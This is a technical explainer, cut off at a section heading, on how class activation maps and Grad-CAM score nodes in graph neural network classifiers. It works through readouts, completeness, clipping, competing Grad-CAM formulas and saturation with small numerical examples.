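# Class activation maps and Grad-CAM for graph neural network classifiers: how node scores are computed, what they show and where they fail

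## Graph classifiers and the question a node score answers

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them. These networks are commonly used to classify whole graphs, for example to estimate whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Class activation maps (CAM) and their gradient-weighted form, Grad-CAM, score each node's contribution to a class, and software displays the scores as a heat map over the graph.

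Researchers first devised both methods for image classifiers. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted them to graphs and tried them on molecules and on scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph. The step from images to graphs is fairly short, since an image is itself a graph, a regular lattice with one node per pixel. But the results can be harder to check. Most people can see whether a highlighted patch of a photograph covers the animal named in the label, but few know which atoms of a molecule should be highlighted. Pope and colleagues give this as a reason to want explanations for graphs even more than for images. It is also a reason for caution, because a wrong map of a molecule can look as plausible as a right one.

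### A molecule as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *Graph Data Modeling* (Barraza-Chavez, Barghout and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for chemists, uses the example of glucose 6-phosphate, whose graph has 16 nodes and 16 edges when hydrogens are left out.

Each atom has a short list of numbers, its node features. In a minimal version, three numbers encode the element (carbon is 1, 0, 0, and oxygen and phosphorus each have the 1 in a different position), and three more encode whether the atom has zero, one or two hydrogens. The features of all 16 atoms form a 16-by-6 table. A second table, the adjacency matrix, records the bonds. It has one row and one column per atom, with a 1 where a bond joins two atoms and a 0 everywhere else.

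The choice of representation limits what a heat map can show. If hydrogens are also nodes, the same molecule becomes a graph of 29 nodes and 29 edges. In the 16-node version, hydrogens can't receive scores, and any contribution they make counts toward the scores of the heavier atoms they are bonded to.

### From node features to node activations

Each layer of the network recomputes every node's numbers from the node's own old numbers and those of its neighbours, a procedure called message passing. Barraza-Chavez and colleagues break it into three steps. The network gathers the numbers relevant to a node, combines those from the neighbours with a function such as a sum, mean or maximum, and applies a small trained function to the result to get the node's new numbers. The order in which the atoms are listed is arbitrary, so the combining function must give the same result in any order. Each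 layer carries information one step along the edges, so L layers carry it L steps.

A node's activation at a given layer is the vector of numbers that the layer outputs for that node. A channel is one coordinate of these vectors, taken across all the nodes.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier networks fit this scheme and differ only in the functions they use for the messages, the update and the final output. For CAM the most important variant is the graph convolution layer, which comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They built it to classify single nodes, such as papers in a citation network, and Pope and colleagues reused it for whole graphs. In matrix form the layer is

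F^l = σ(V F^(l−1) W^l)

Here F^(l−1) is the table of node activations that enters layer l, with one row per node, and F^0 is the table of input features. The matrix V mixes each node with its neighbours. The trained weight matrix W^l mixes the channels in the same way for every node. The function σ is nonlinear, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

V is a normalised adjacency matrix. To build it, one first puts a 1 in each place on the diagonal of the adjacency matrix, so that every node counts as its own neighbour and keeps some of its old activation. Then one divides the entry for nodes i and j by √(d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of neighbours of node i, itself included. The division stops well-connected nodes from dominating. It also guards against numbers that blow up or fade away when many layers follow one another. For four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, the end nodes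 have d = 2 and the middle nodes d = 3, and V comes out as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

For node B, the layer adds 0.41 times A's activation, 0.33 times B's own and 0.33 times C's, then multiplies the sum by W and applies σ.

If the adjacency matrix holds only zeros and ones, V does not record whether a bond is single or double. Pope and colleagues include some of that information in the node features, through each atom's hybridisation and valence. The abbreviation "GCN" (graph convolutional network) does not always mean the Kipf and Welling layer. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, by Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, benchmarks CAM and other attribution methods on several kinds of network, and takes its "GCN" from an earlier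 design by David Duvenaud and colleagues.

### From node activations to a class score

The last layer produces one activation vector per node. Molecules differ in size, but a classifier needs an input of fixed length, so a step called the readout combines the node activations into one vector for the graph. Pope and colleagues averaged each channel over the nodes. Their last layer had 512 channels, so every molecule was represented by 512 numbers. Other networks use a sum, a maximum, or an attention-weighted average, in which trained weights set how much each node counts.

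Gilmer and colleagues use the word "readout" for everything after the last round of message passing. For CAM it helps to keep the head separate, meaning the part of the network that turns the graph vector into class scores, because CAM multiplies each node's final activation by the class's output weights and so needs a very simple head. The head in Pope and colleagues' network is one weighted sum per class:

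y^c = Σ_k w_k^c e_k

where e_k is the mean of channel k and w_k^c is the weight of that channel for class c. The score y^c is the logit of the class. It can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. For a single yes-or-no output, the sigmoid function does the same job.

A small example makes this concrete. Take the path A–B–C–D again, and suppose that the last layer has two channels and leaves the nodes with these activations:

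| Node | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |

Class 1 has output weights (1, −1) and class 0 has (−1, 1), with no constant terms (biases). The logit of class 1 is 2 − 1 = 1 and the logit of class 0 is −2 + 1 = −1. Softmax then gives class 1 a probability of about 0.88. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 2 and 0 would also give 0.88.

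Many scoring methods rely on gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes, with everything else fixed. If A's value in channel 1 rises from 4 to 5, the channel mean rises from 2 to 2.25 and the logit of class 1 rises from 1 to 1.25, so the gradient is 0.25. Gradients take little extra compute because backpropagation, the standard training procedure, already computes them.

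### Attribution methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector with one number per input feature, which gives that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents absence, such as an all-black image. For molecules, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use a graph of the same shape in which every atom and bond has the type "unspecified". CAM fits the definition of attribution only loosely because it scores the final activations. It assumes that these activations reflect the importance of the input nodes, an assumption that the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes as heuristic and possibly untrue.

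Researchers usually compare CAM and Grad-CAM with some of the following methods. Plain gradients score a node by the size of the logit's gradient with respect to the node's input features. Gradient times input multiplies each of those gradients by the feature's value and adds up the products. Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline. Excitation backpropagation starts with a probability of 1 on the chosen class and passes it back layer by layer. At each unit, it divides the probability among the units below in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, ignoring negative weights. Occlusion removes a node or an edge and records how far the output falls. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a mask that keeps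 a small subgraph and a few node features while preserving the prediction as well as it can.

These methods can disagree even on a function of one variable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so plain gradients and gradient times input give x no credit, although the output would be 0 at the baseline x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

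It is still unclear which method works best on graphs. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparisons have produced mixed results and that plain gradients often beat more elaborate methods. The question is probably hard to settle partly because the methods measure different things and people want different things from a heat map.

### Three questions about a heat map

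To show which nodes the logit is computed from, we divide it among them using values that are fixed once the network has run. In the four-node example, this means splitting a logit of 1 into shares for A, B, C and D. We would expect A to get a large share, because it has the largest value in the channel that counts for class 1 and zero in the channel that counts against it.

Finding out whether the prediction would change without a node requires running at least part of the network again. Ying and colleagues describe a node as a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the prediction. The result depends on how the node is removed. If A is left out of the average and nothing else changes, the other three activations average to (1.33, 1.33), the logit of class 1 falls to 0, and its probability falls to 0.5. If A is deleted from the input graph, the layers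 run on a shorter path and B no longer receives anything from A, so the table of final activations above is not enough to work out the new logit. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out, for images, that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The same could happen with a molecule that is missing an atom.

Whether an atom's node matters in the world is a question about chemistry, and no calculation on the network can answer it. Pope and colleagues collected the groups of atoms that Grad-CAM highlighted most often relative to how common they were. The top results included amides, sulfonamides and aromatic structures. Chemists would recognise all of these as plausible functional groups, but the researchers left their validity for experiments to determine.

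A network can predict well from features that merely accompany the real cause. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues created such a case. They labelled molecules by whether they contained a certain group, P, and then raised the share of P-containing training molecules that also contained a second group, Q. As the overlap grew, the networks got better at detecting P and Q together and worse at detecting P by itself. An accurate map of such a network should highlight Q as well as P, so a chemist who read it as a list of the groups that determine the label would be wrong about Q even though the map was accurate.

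The same ambiguity makes a strange-looking map hard to diagnose. If the highlighted atoms seem irrelevant, the scoring method may have failed, or the network may really depend on those atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that separates faults in the method from faults in the model, or either one from the side effects of altering the input. In one of their examples, a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients highlighted some of the leaf. A test based on a box around the butterfly would count this as an error, but the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the insect.

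## Class activation maps: splitting a class score over the nodes

CAM divides a class logit among the nodes, using only numbers that the network has already produced. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for photographs. The networks were trained on labels for whole images, without boxes marking the objects, but CAM still recovered the objects' rough locations. *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks* (Arslan, Ktena and colleagues, June 2018) applied the method to graphs in a study of brain networks. Pope and colleagues at HRL Laboratories posted a preprint on molecules about six months later and presented their work at a conference in 2019. The two groups used different graph convolution layers, but the derivation is the same for both because CAM starts from the final activations and both networks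 end with a mean readout and a linear head.

### Deriving the score

With this readout and head, the logit y^c is the sum of the channel means weighted by w_k^c, usually plus a constant, the bias b^c. Let F_(k,n) be the value of channel k at node n after the last layer, and N the number of nodes. Writing out the means in full gives

y^c = b^c + Σ_k w_k^c (1/N) Σ_n F_(k,n)

A finite sum comes to the same total in any order, so we can add up the channels first and the nodes second:

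y^c = b^c + (1/N) Σ_n s_n^c, where s_n^c = Σ_k w_k^c F_(k,n)

The CAM score of node n for class c is s_n^c, and the scores with their signs kept form the signed map. Their average plus the bias equals the logit. Researchers call this property completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output, apart from a stated constant and, here, the factor 1/N.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) points out for images that a linear layer and an average can be applied in either order without changing the network's output. We can therefore apply the class weights to each node separately and average afterwards. Apart from the bias, a node's CAM score is the logit that the head would give to a graph in which every node had that node's final activation.

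For the path A–B–C–D, class 1 has weights (1, −1) and no bias, which gives these scores:

| Node | From channel 1 | From channel 2 | CAM score | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The four scores average 1, which is the logit. A contributes an amount equal to the full logit, and the contributions of C and D cancel. B scores zero although both of its channels are active, because one raises the class score and the other lowers it by the same amount.

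### What happens to the negative scores

Zhou and colleagues and Arslan and colleagues keep both positive and negative scores in the map. Pope and colleagues use ReLU to set the negative scores to zero. This step comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), where it was meant to show only the features that raise the score of the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the places with negative scores for "cat" may well belong to the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without the ReLU were worse at locating objects.

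In the example, clipping leaves A at 4 and D at 2 but changes C's negative score to 0, the same as B's. The map no longer shows any evidence against class 1, and the average rises to 1.5, which is more than the logit. The map for class 0 is even more misleading. Its signed scores are −4, 0, 2 and −2, with an average of −1, but after clipping only the 2 at C remains. A reader would see one node in favour of class 0 and none against it, although the network gives that class a probability of about 0.12.

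Clipping is easier to justify for finding a cat in an image than for a molecule, where an atom with a negative score needn't belong to another object. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) notes that polar atoms tend to impede diffusion into cells. A chemist trying to make a drug more permeable would want to know about these atoms, but a clipped map for "permeable" would leave them blank. With two classes, the missing atoms may appear in the map for the other class. They all do in the example, but only because the two classes have exactly opposite weights.

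Software usually rescales the map as well. If we divide the clipped scores by the largest one, A gets 1 and D gets 0.5. This discards the size of the logit, so the highest-scoring atom in a molecule gets a 1 whether the network strongly favours the class or barely does. Pope and colleagues instead divided by the total over all nodes and both classes. In the example that total is 8, so A gets 0.5 and D gets 0.25 for class 1, and C gets 0.25 for class 0. This preserves the balance between the two maps but still discards the size of the logit.

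Kim and colleagues conclude that CAM violates completeness. This is true of the clipped and rescaled map, and they also warn that a zero in that map does not mean the network is insensitive to that place. But they require the scores to add up to the class probability, and even the signed map's scores do not, because softmax is not linear. The signed map splits the logit, and showing positive and negative scores in different colours would keep that split visible.

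### When the scores add up

This split requires a linear head. Suppose the head instead computes ReLU(e_1 − 1.5), where e_1 is the mean of channel 1. In the example e_1 is 2, so the output is 0.5. If we keep A's activation and set the others to zero, e_1 falls to 1 and the output is 0. Keeping only B, only C or only D also gives 0. The output comes from the nodes jointly, and there are no fixed class weights for dividing it among them. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, give this as their reason for redesigning the usual molecular network, which pools all the atoms and then applies several nonlinear layers. Grad-CAM can produce a map for such a network by using gradients as weights, but the node scores need not add up to the prediction, and Ji measured an "extremely large" gap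 between their sum and the prediction.

The readout has to be a mean or a sum. With a maximum, channel 1 takes its value of 4 from A, and channel 2 takes its value of 2 from B or C, which are tied. The logit for class 1 is then 4 − 2 = 2, whereas the CAM scores sum to 4 and average 1. D contributes nothing to this logit, but CAM still gives it a score of 2. Zhou and colleagues argue that the choice also affects what a network learns, because averaging rewards it for responding to the whole object, while with a maximum one distinctive part is enough. When they trained the same image network both ways, classification was about equally good, but the averaging version was somewhat better at locating objects, with an error of 43.0% against 45.3% when five guesses were allowed.

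An attention readout is a partial exception. If node n has attention weight a_n, the logit is the bias plus Σ_n a_n s_n, so the split is exact once we multiply each score by its weight. Scores without the weights can be badly misleading. With weights of 0.1 for A, B and D and 0.7 for C, the logit in the example is −0.8, yet plain CAM still ranks A first with a score of 4. Even the weighted split treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on the activations and would change if the nodes did.

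Even this repair doesn't work for more elaborate readouts. *Physical Pooling Functions in Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Schweidtmann, Rittig and colleagues, 2022) describes several. Set2set computes attention over several rounds with a recurrent network. The network's state makes up half of the graph vector and can't be simply divided among the nodes. DiffPool merges nodes into clusters step by step. SortPool sorts the nodes and cuts or pads the list to a fixed length, so some nodes may be dropped.

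The bias should be reported separately from the node scores. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) treats a linear head as an ordinary regression on the final activations, with the bias as a separate term that is the same for every input. If the bias in the example were 0.5, the logit would be 1.5, and the nodes would account for 1 of it. Adding 0.5 to every node's score would restore the total, but B would then appear to support class 1. Zhou and colleagues avoided the issue by setting the bias to zero, which they say had little or no effect on accuracy. The effect may be larger on other tasks. Musiał and colleagues consider a bias crucial when the labels aren't centred on zero, because without one the network has to spread the typical label value over the parts of the molecule.

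### Mean, sum and the size of the graph

With a sum readout, the factor 1/N disappears and the logit is b^c + Σ_n s_n^c, which is 4 in the example. If the graph gains four nodes that each score 0.5 and nothing else changes, the sum rises from 4 to 6 but the mean falls from 1 to 0.75. A node with a positive score therefore contributes a positive share of the logit under either readout, but under a mean readout, adding a node that scores below the average lowers the logit.

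Whether a sum or a mean readout is right depends on the property. A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, which an average can't produce. Schweidtmann and colleagues trained networks to predict the weights of alkanes (simple hydrocarbons) with up to 30 carbon atoms. On molecules held out from training, the average error was 0.06 grams per mole with a sum readout and 0.7 with a mean. They recommend sums for properties that grow with the molecule. Toxicity often depends mainly on particular groups of atoms, and a network that predicts it by adding up scores could assign a high logit to a molecule merely because it is large.

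Zhou and colleagues call their readout an average but write it as a sum. This is harmless for images, because all image maps from a given network have the same number of positions and rescaling removes the constant factor, but graphs vary in size. Under a mean readout, a node score of 4 contributes 1 to the logit of a four-node graph and 0.1 to that of a 40-node graph, so comparing atoms across molecules requires dividing each score by the number of nodes, N, first.

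### What the simple head costs

Pope and colleagues acknowledge that CAM can't be applied to networks with several fully connected layers before the output, and say they put the classifier directly after the readout so that they could use CAM. Anyone whose network is built differently has to change and retrain it first. Selvaraju and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer Grad-CAM. They report that the CAM version of VGG-16, a well-known image network, misclassified 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original.

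Zhou and colleagues found that most of their image networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. The exception was AlexNet, whose error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. When they added two convolutional layers just before the readout, the error fell to 44.9%. CAM doesn't work with nonlinear layers after the readout, but a designer can put as many as needed before it, in graph networks as well as image networks.

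Some researchers now deliberately choose an additive design. Musiał and colleagues cut each molecule into chemical fragments, use a small nonlinear network to compute each fragment's contribution, and add the contributions and a bias to get the prediction. On seven artificial tasks, such as detecting phosphorus or counting rings, their network classified about as well as standard ones, and clearly better on one task.

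The newest comparison on real measurements suggests that adding up strictly separate atom scores makes predictions worse on some tasks. Ji trained networks on 11 drug-related properties, using 14,539 molecules. A version that computed each atom's score from that atom's final activation alone, then added up the scores, predicted solubility and permeability less well than an ordinary pooled network. Performance recovered when Ji also supplied every atom's score with a summary of the whole molecule. The scores still add up exactly, but each now depends directly on all the atoms. Designers who want a map they can audit may find the small loss on some tasks acceptable, but there is less reason to accept it when the network already exists and works well.

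### Final activations and input features

Completeness applies only to the last step of the computation. It guarantees that the final activation at A contributes 1 to the logit, but it doesn't show where that activation came from. After three layers, A's activation can depend on the input features of every node in the path, including D. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an image network with CAM as very complicated up to the score map and linear after it, and calls the step from the map back to the original pixels "a huge leap of trust". The book accepts this step as roughly sound for images because image networks preserve local information. Whether a graph network does so depends on how far its layers have mixed information between nodes.

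In game theory, the Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add to the team's winnings over every order in which the players could join. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that CAM scores are Shapley values when a mean readout and a linear head follow the map. This holds because, with absent activations set to zero and N held fixed, adding node n changes the logit by s_n/N regardless of which nodes have already joined. The result has the same limit, however, because the players are the final activations rather than the input features. Integrated gradients does divide the output among the input features, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied it this way to the atoms and atom pairs of a molecule.

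In Ji's network, the atom scores add up exactly to the prediction, but each score can also reflect the rest of the molecule. Ji's experiments show this by comparing pairs of molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment. If each score reflected only its own atom, the core's total would stay the same when the fragment changed. Instead, it shifted substantially for most properties. The main exception was logD, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, which is in reality close to a sum of atom contributions. The core's total shifted less in the version without the whole-molecule summary, but that version predicted less well.

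Musiał and colleagues tried to limit the mixing directly by penalising the weights that carry information between fragments. A stronger penalty made the explanations more accurate when the task was to detect phosphorus. When the task was to recognise a family of structures that often give false positives in drug screening, the explanations were best with no penalty, because that task needs information from distant parts of the molecule.

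## Grad-CAM on graphs: gradients in place of output weights

Grad-CAM replaces each of CAM's output weights with a gradient. Backpropagation can compute this gradient for almost any head, so users don't have to rebuild or retrain the network. But the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the logit, and users have to choose which layer to score. Researchers also use the name Grad-CAM for two different formulas, which can give different maps for the same network.

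### The channel weights

Pope and colleagues define the weight of channel k for class c, at whichever layer they want to score, as

α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_n ∂y^c/∂F_(k,n)

where F_(k,n) is now the value of channel k at node n after that layer. The weight is therefore the average of the nodes' gradients, and the score of node n is

g_n^c = Σ_k α_k^c F_(k,n)

These scores form the signed map, which Pope and colleagues clip with ReLU as they do for CAM. The calculation takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each class.

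With a mean readout and a linear head, this gives CAM again. F_(k,n) affects the logit only through the channel mean e_k, to which it contributes with a factor of 1/N, and e_k has the weight w_k^c in the logit. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/N at every node. Averaging N equal numbers changes nothing, so α_k^c = w_k^c/N and

g_n^c = (1/N) Σ_k w_k^c F_(k,n) = s_n^c/N

For the example path A–B–C–D, the channel weights for class 1 are 0.25 and −0.25, and the four nodes score 1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5. These scores are the same shares of the logit that CAM gave, and they add up to 1. With a sum readout, the gradient is w_k^c itself, so Grad-CAM equals CAM with no scaling factor.

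The factor 1/N doesn't affect how nodes rank within one graph, and it disappears when software rescales the map. Without rescaling, the factor makes scores comparable across graphs of different sizes. Because Pope and colleagues designed their network for CAM, Grad-CAM and CAM must give the same map at its last layer, apart from this factor.

### Two formulas with one name

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also test a method that they call GradCAM, but they leave out the averaging. They multiply each node's activation by the gradient at that same node:

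h_n^c = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂F_(k,n)) F_(k,n)

They describe it as an extension of gradient times input that uses the activations of an intermediate layer in place of the input features, so a clearer name is gradient-times-activation. Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, adopt the same definition for a benchmark of drug-discovery tasks. Xing, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DS-GCNs*, use it on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They cite Pope and colleagues but weight each brain region by its own gradient.

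Other groups keep the average. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, apply Pope and colleagues' formula to graphs of the cells in breast tissue, and Ji applies it to drug-like molecules. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, use it as a step towards scores for edges. The studies also differ in several other choices:

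| Study | Gradient | Output | Layer | ReLU on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Averaged over nodes | Logit | Last, or mean of all | Yes |
| Jaume and colleagues | Averaged over nodes | Logit | Mean of all | Yes |
| Ji | Averaged over nodes | Predicted quantity | Last | No |
| Kasanishi and colleagues | Averaged over nodes | Model output | A chosen message-passing step | No |
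| Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues | Each node's own | Prediction | Last, or mean of all | No |
| Rao and colleagues | Each node's own | Prediction | Last, or mean of all | No |
| Xing and colleagues | Each node's own | Class probability | The single graph layer | Yes |

If a paper gives only the name of the method, readers can't tell which formula produced its maps.

### When the two formulas agree

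In many networks the choice makes no difference at the last layer. Suppose the readout is a mean and the head is any differentiable function H of the channel means, with as many layers as the designer likes. A small change in F_(k,n) changes e_k by 1/N of that amount, so the chain rule gives

∂y^c/∂F_(k,n) = (1/N) ∂H/∂e_k

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so every node has the same gradient in a given channel. The average therefore equals each node's own gradient, and the two formulas give the same score. The same holds for a sum readout, which only removes the factor 1/N. Jaume and colleagues, for example, use a mean readout followed by a two-layer classifier, so either formula would produce the same map at the last layer of their network.

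The formulas give different results with a maximum readout. If the logit in the four-node example is the maximum of channel 1, its value is 4 and comes from node A. The gradient is then 1 at A and 0 at the other three nodes, so the averaged weight is 0.25.

| Node | Channel 1 | Own gradient | Gradient times activation | Node-averaged Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
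| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient-times-activation assigns the whole logit of 4 to A. The averaged version gives B and D each half of A's score, even though either could fall to zero or rise to 3 without changing the logit. The averaged version's scores add up to 2.

Attention readouts cause a similar problem. Suppose the attention weights are fixed at their earlier values, 0.1 for A, B and D and 0.7 for C. Gradient-times-activation then gives A to D scores of 0.4, 0, −1.4 and 0.2, which add up to the logit of −0.8. Averaging the gradients over the nodes removes the effect of the attention weights, because they sum to 1, and the scores become 1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5. These are the same scores as for a plain mean readout, and they add up to +1 although the logit is negative. In practice, backpropagation through the attention weights would add a term to both versions.

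At earlier layers the formulas differ even with a mean readout, because the nodes' values must pass through at least one more round of message passing. Suppose one graph convolution layer remains, with a single channel, a weight of 1 and only positive values. A node's gradient is then proportional to the sum of its column in the matrix V. For the path, the sums are 0.91 at the two ends and 1.07 in the middle, so averaging changes the weights little. For a hub with nine neighbours that have no other links, the sum is 2.11 at the hub and 0.72 at each neighbour. The average is 0.86, so the averaged formula gives the hub well under half of its actual weight. ReLU adds further differences, because it blocks the gradient wherever a unit in the next layer outputs zero.

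### The case against averaging

The main argument against averaging comes from research on images. Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM multiplies a whole channel by a single number, so the channel's contribution to the map has the same pattern as its activations, or that pattern with every sign reversed. If the network uses a channel as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another, the average hides this. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position before summing over channels. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues applied the same gradient-times-activation formula to graphs, under the name GradCAM, in the year HiResCAM was published.

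Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM divides up the class score exactly, apart from the bias, when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every position and channel. Most graph classifiers can't use one, because molecules differ in size and their atoms have no fixed order. Classifiers for brain networks can, since every subject has the same regions. Xing and colleagues' graphs all have 116 regions, but their classifier has three fully connected layers after the graph layer. Draelos and Carin say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to be exact for such networks.

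They also measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero, but this isn't independent evidence, because they computed the correct answer from the same products of weights and activations. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) provide a better test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained an image network with the weights from the lower part of the last activation map fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network's top five predictions still included the right label for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the part visible to the network and another of the same kind in the invisible part.

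Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animals. The L2 norm of its map within the invisible strip was about 0.22 of the norm of the whole map. HiResCAM's fraction was exactly zero, because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero. Grad-CAM++, which uses second and third derivatives to weight the positions before averaging, did worse than Grad-CAM, at about 0.29. Jaume and colleagues' adaptation of Grad-CAM++ to graphs also gives each channel a single weight for all nodes, so it doesn't remove the problem.

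HiResCAM also erred in this test, leaving 61% of the image blank although only 24% was invisible to the network. The strip that was visible but left blank had no direct route to the output, but convolutions carried information from it into the part of the activation map that the network used. The same thing can happen in a graph with a maximum readout. In the example above, A's activation of 4 may depend heavily on B's input features, even though B scores zero.

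Draelos and Carin concede that Grad-CAM is somewhat better at outlining objects. With one of their two networks, the overlap between the map and the true outline was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM, and with the other it was 29.4% and 28.9%. They suggest that averaging spreads the map beyond the places the network used, which helps to cover the whole object. This is a reason to use Grad-CAM for finding objects, but not for showing what a prediction was computed from.

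In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) treat Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as opposite ends of a range. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every row with the average row, while HiResCAM keeps the table as it is. Between these extremes, one can use singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the table and keep only a few. They prove that the best single pattern always approximates the gradients at least as well as the average does, and that the two are equally good only when a uniform pattern is already the strongest. After a mean or sum readout all the rows are identical, so on most graph classifiers averaging at the last layer leaves the gradients unchanged.

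This may also explain why some users see no difference between the methods. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports very similar heat maps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the image network MobileNetV2, and predicts larger differences at intermediate layers. MobileNetV2 normally averages over positions before its head. If the network in this study did so, the two maps had to be identical at the last layer.

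On graphs, the dispute therefore matters only for maximum and attention readouts, earlier layers, and networks with separate weights for each node. In those cases gradient-times-activation seems better for showing which activations the logit depends on, because it gives a score of zero to any node whose activation can't affect the logit.

### Nonlinear heads and saturation

Neither formula guarantees completeness when the head is nonlinear. A head built from linear layers and ReLU is piecewise linear, so near any given graph the logit equals a constant plus the sum of the channel means multiplied by their gradients. With a mean or sum readout, the Grad-CAM scores add up to this sum. The constant is not assigned to any node, and unlike the bias in CAM, it can change from one graph to the next.

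The constant can be large. In the example, the head ReLU(e_1 − 1.5) outputs 0.5 and its gradient with respect to e_1 is 1, so the nodes score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. These scores add up to 2, and the constant is −1.5. If a ReLU head has no bias terms, the constant is always zero and the scores add up to the logit. If the graph layers have no biases either, as in the graph convolution formula given earlier, gradient-times-activation scores add up to the logit at every layer.

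A saturated head gives the opposite result. Suppose the head computes the function from Sundararajan and colleagues' example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − e_1), which is flat at e_1 = 2. The logit is 1, but every channel weight is zero, so the map is blank under both formulas and the whole logit is in the constant. The nodes still matter, since the logit would be 0 if all their activations were zero. Setting only A's activation to zero lowers e_1 to 1 and leaves the logit at 1, because the remaining nodes are enough. A blank map can therefore mean that the evidence is more than sufficient, and a reader could easily mistake it for a lack of evidence.

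Taking the gradient of a probability adds another source of saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is about 0.1 when the logits differ by 2 and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Pope and colleagues avoid this by using the score before softmax. Xing and colleagues use the probability of Alzheimer's disease and average the maps over all test subjects. Unless they rescaled each map first, the subjects the network classified most confidently counted least in the average.

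Some methods avoid gradients for this reason. Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero everywhere and uses the drop in the output as its weight. In the saturated example, zeroing channel 1 lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the channel gets a positive weight. Score-CAM masks the input with each channel's activations and records the change in the class score. Both need at least one forward pass per channel, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM roughly eight times slower than gradient-based methods. Another option is to apply integrated gradients to the activations, with zero as the baseline. The nodes then score 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which add up to the logit of 1.

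### Which layer to score

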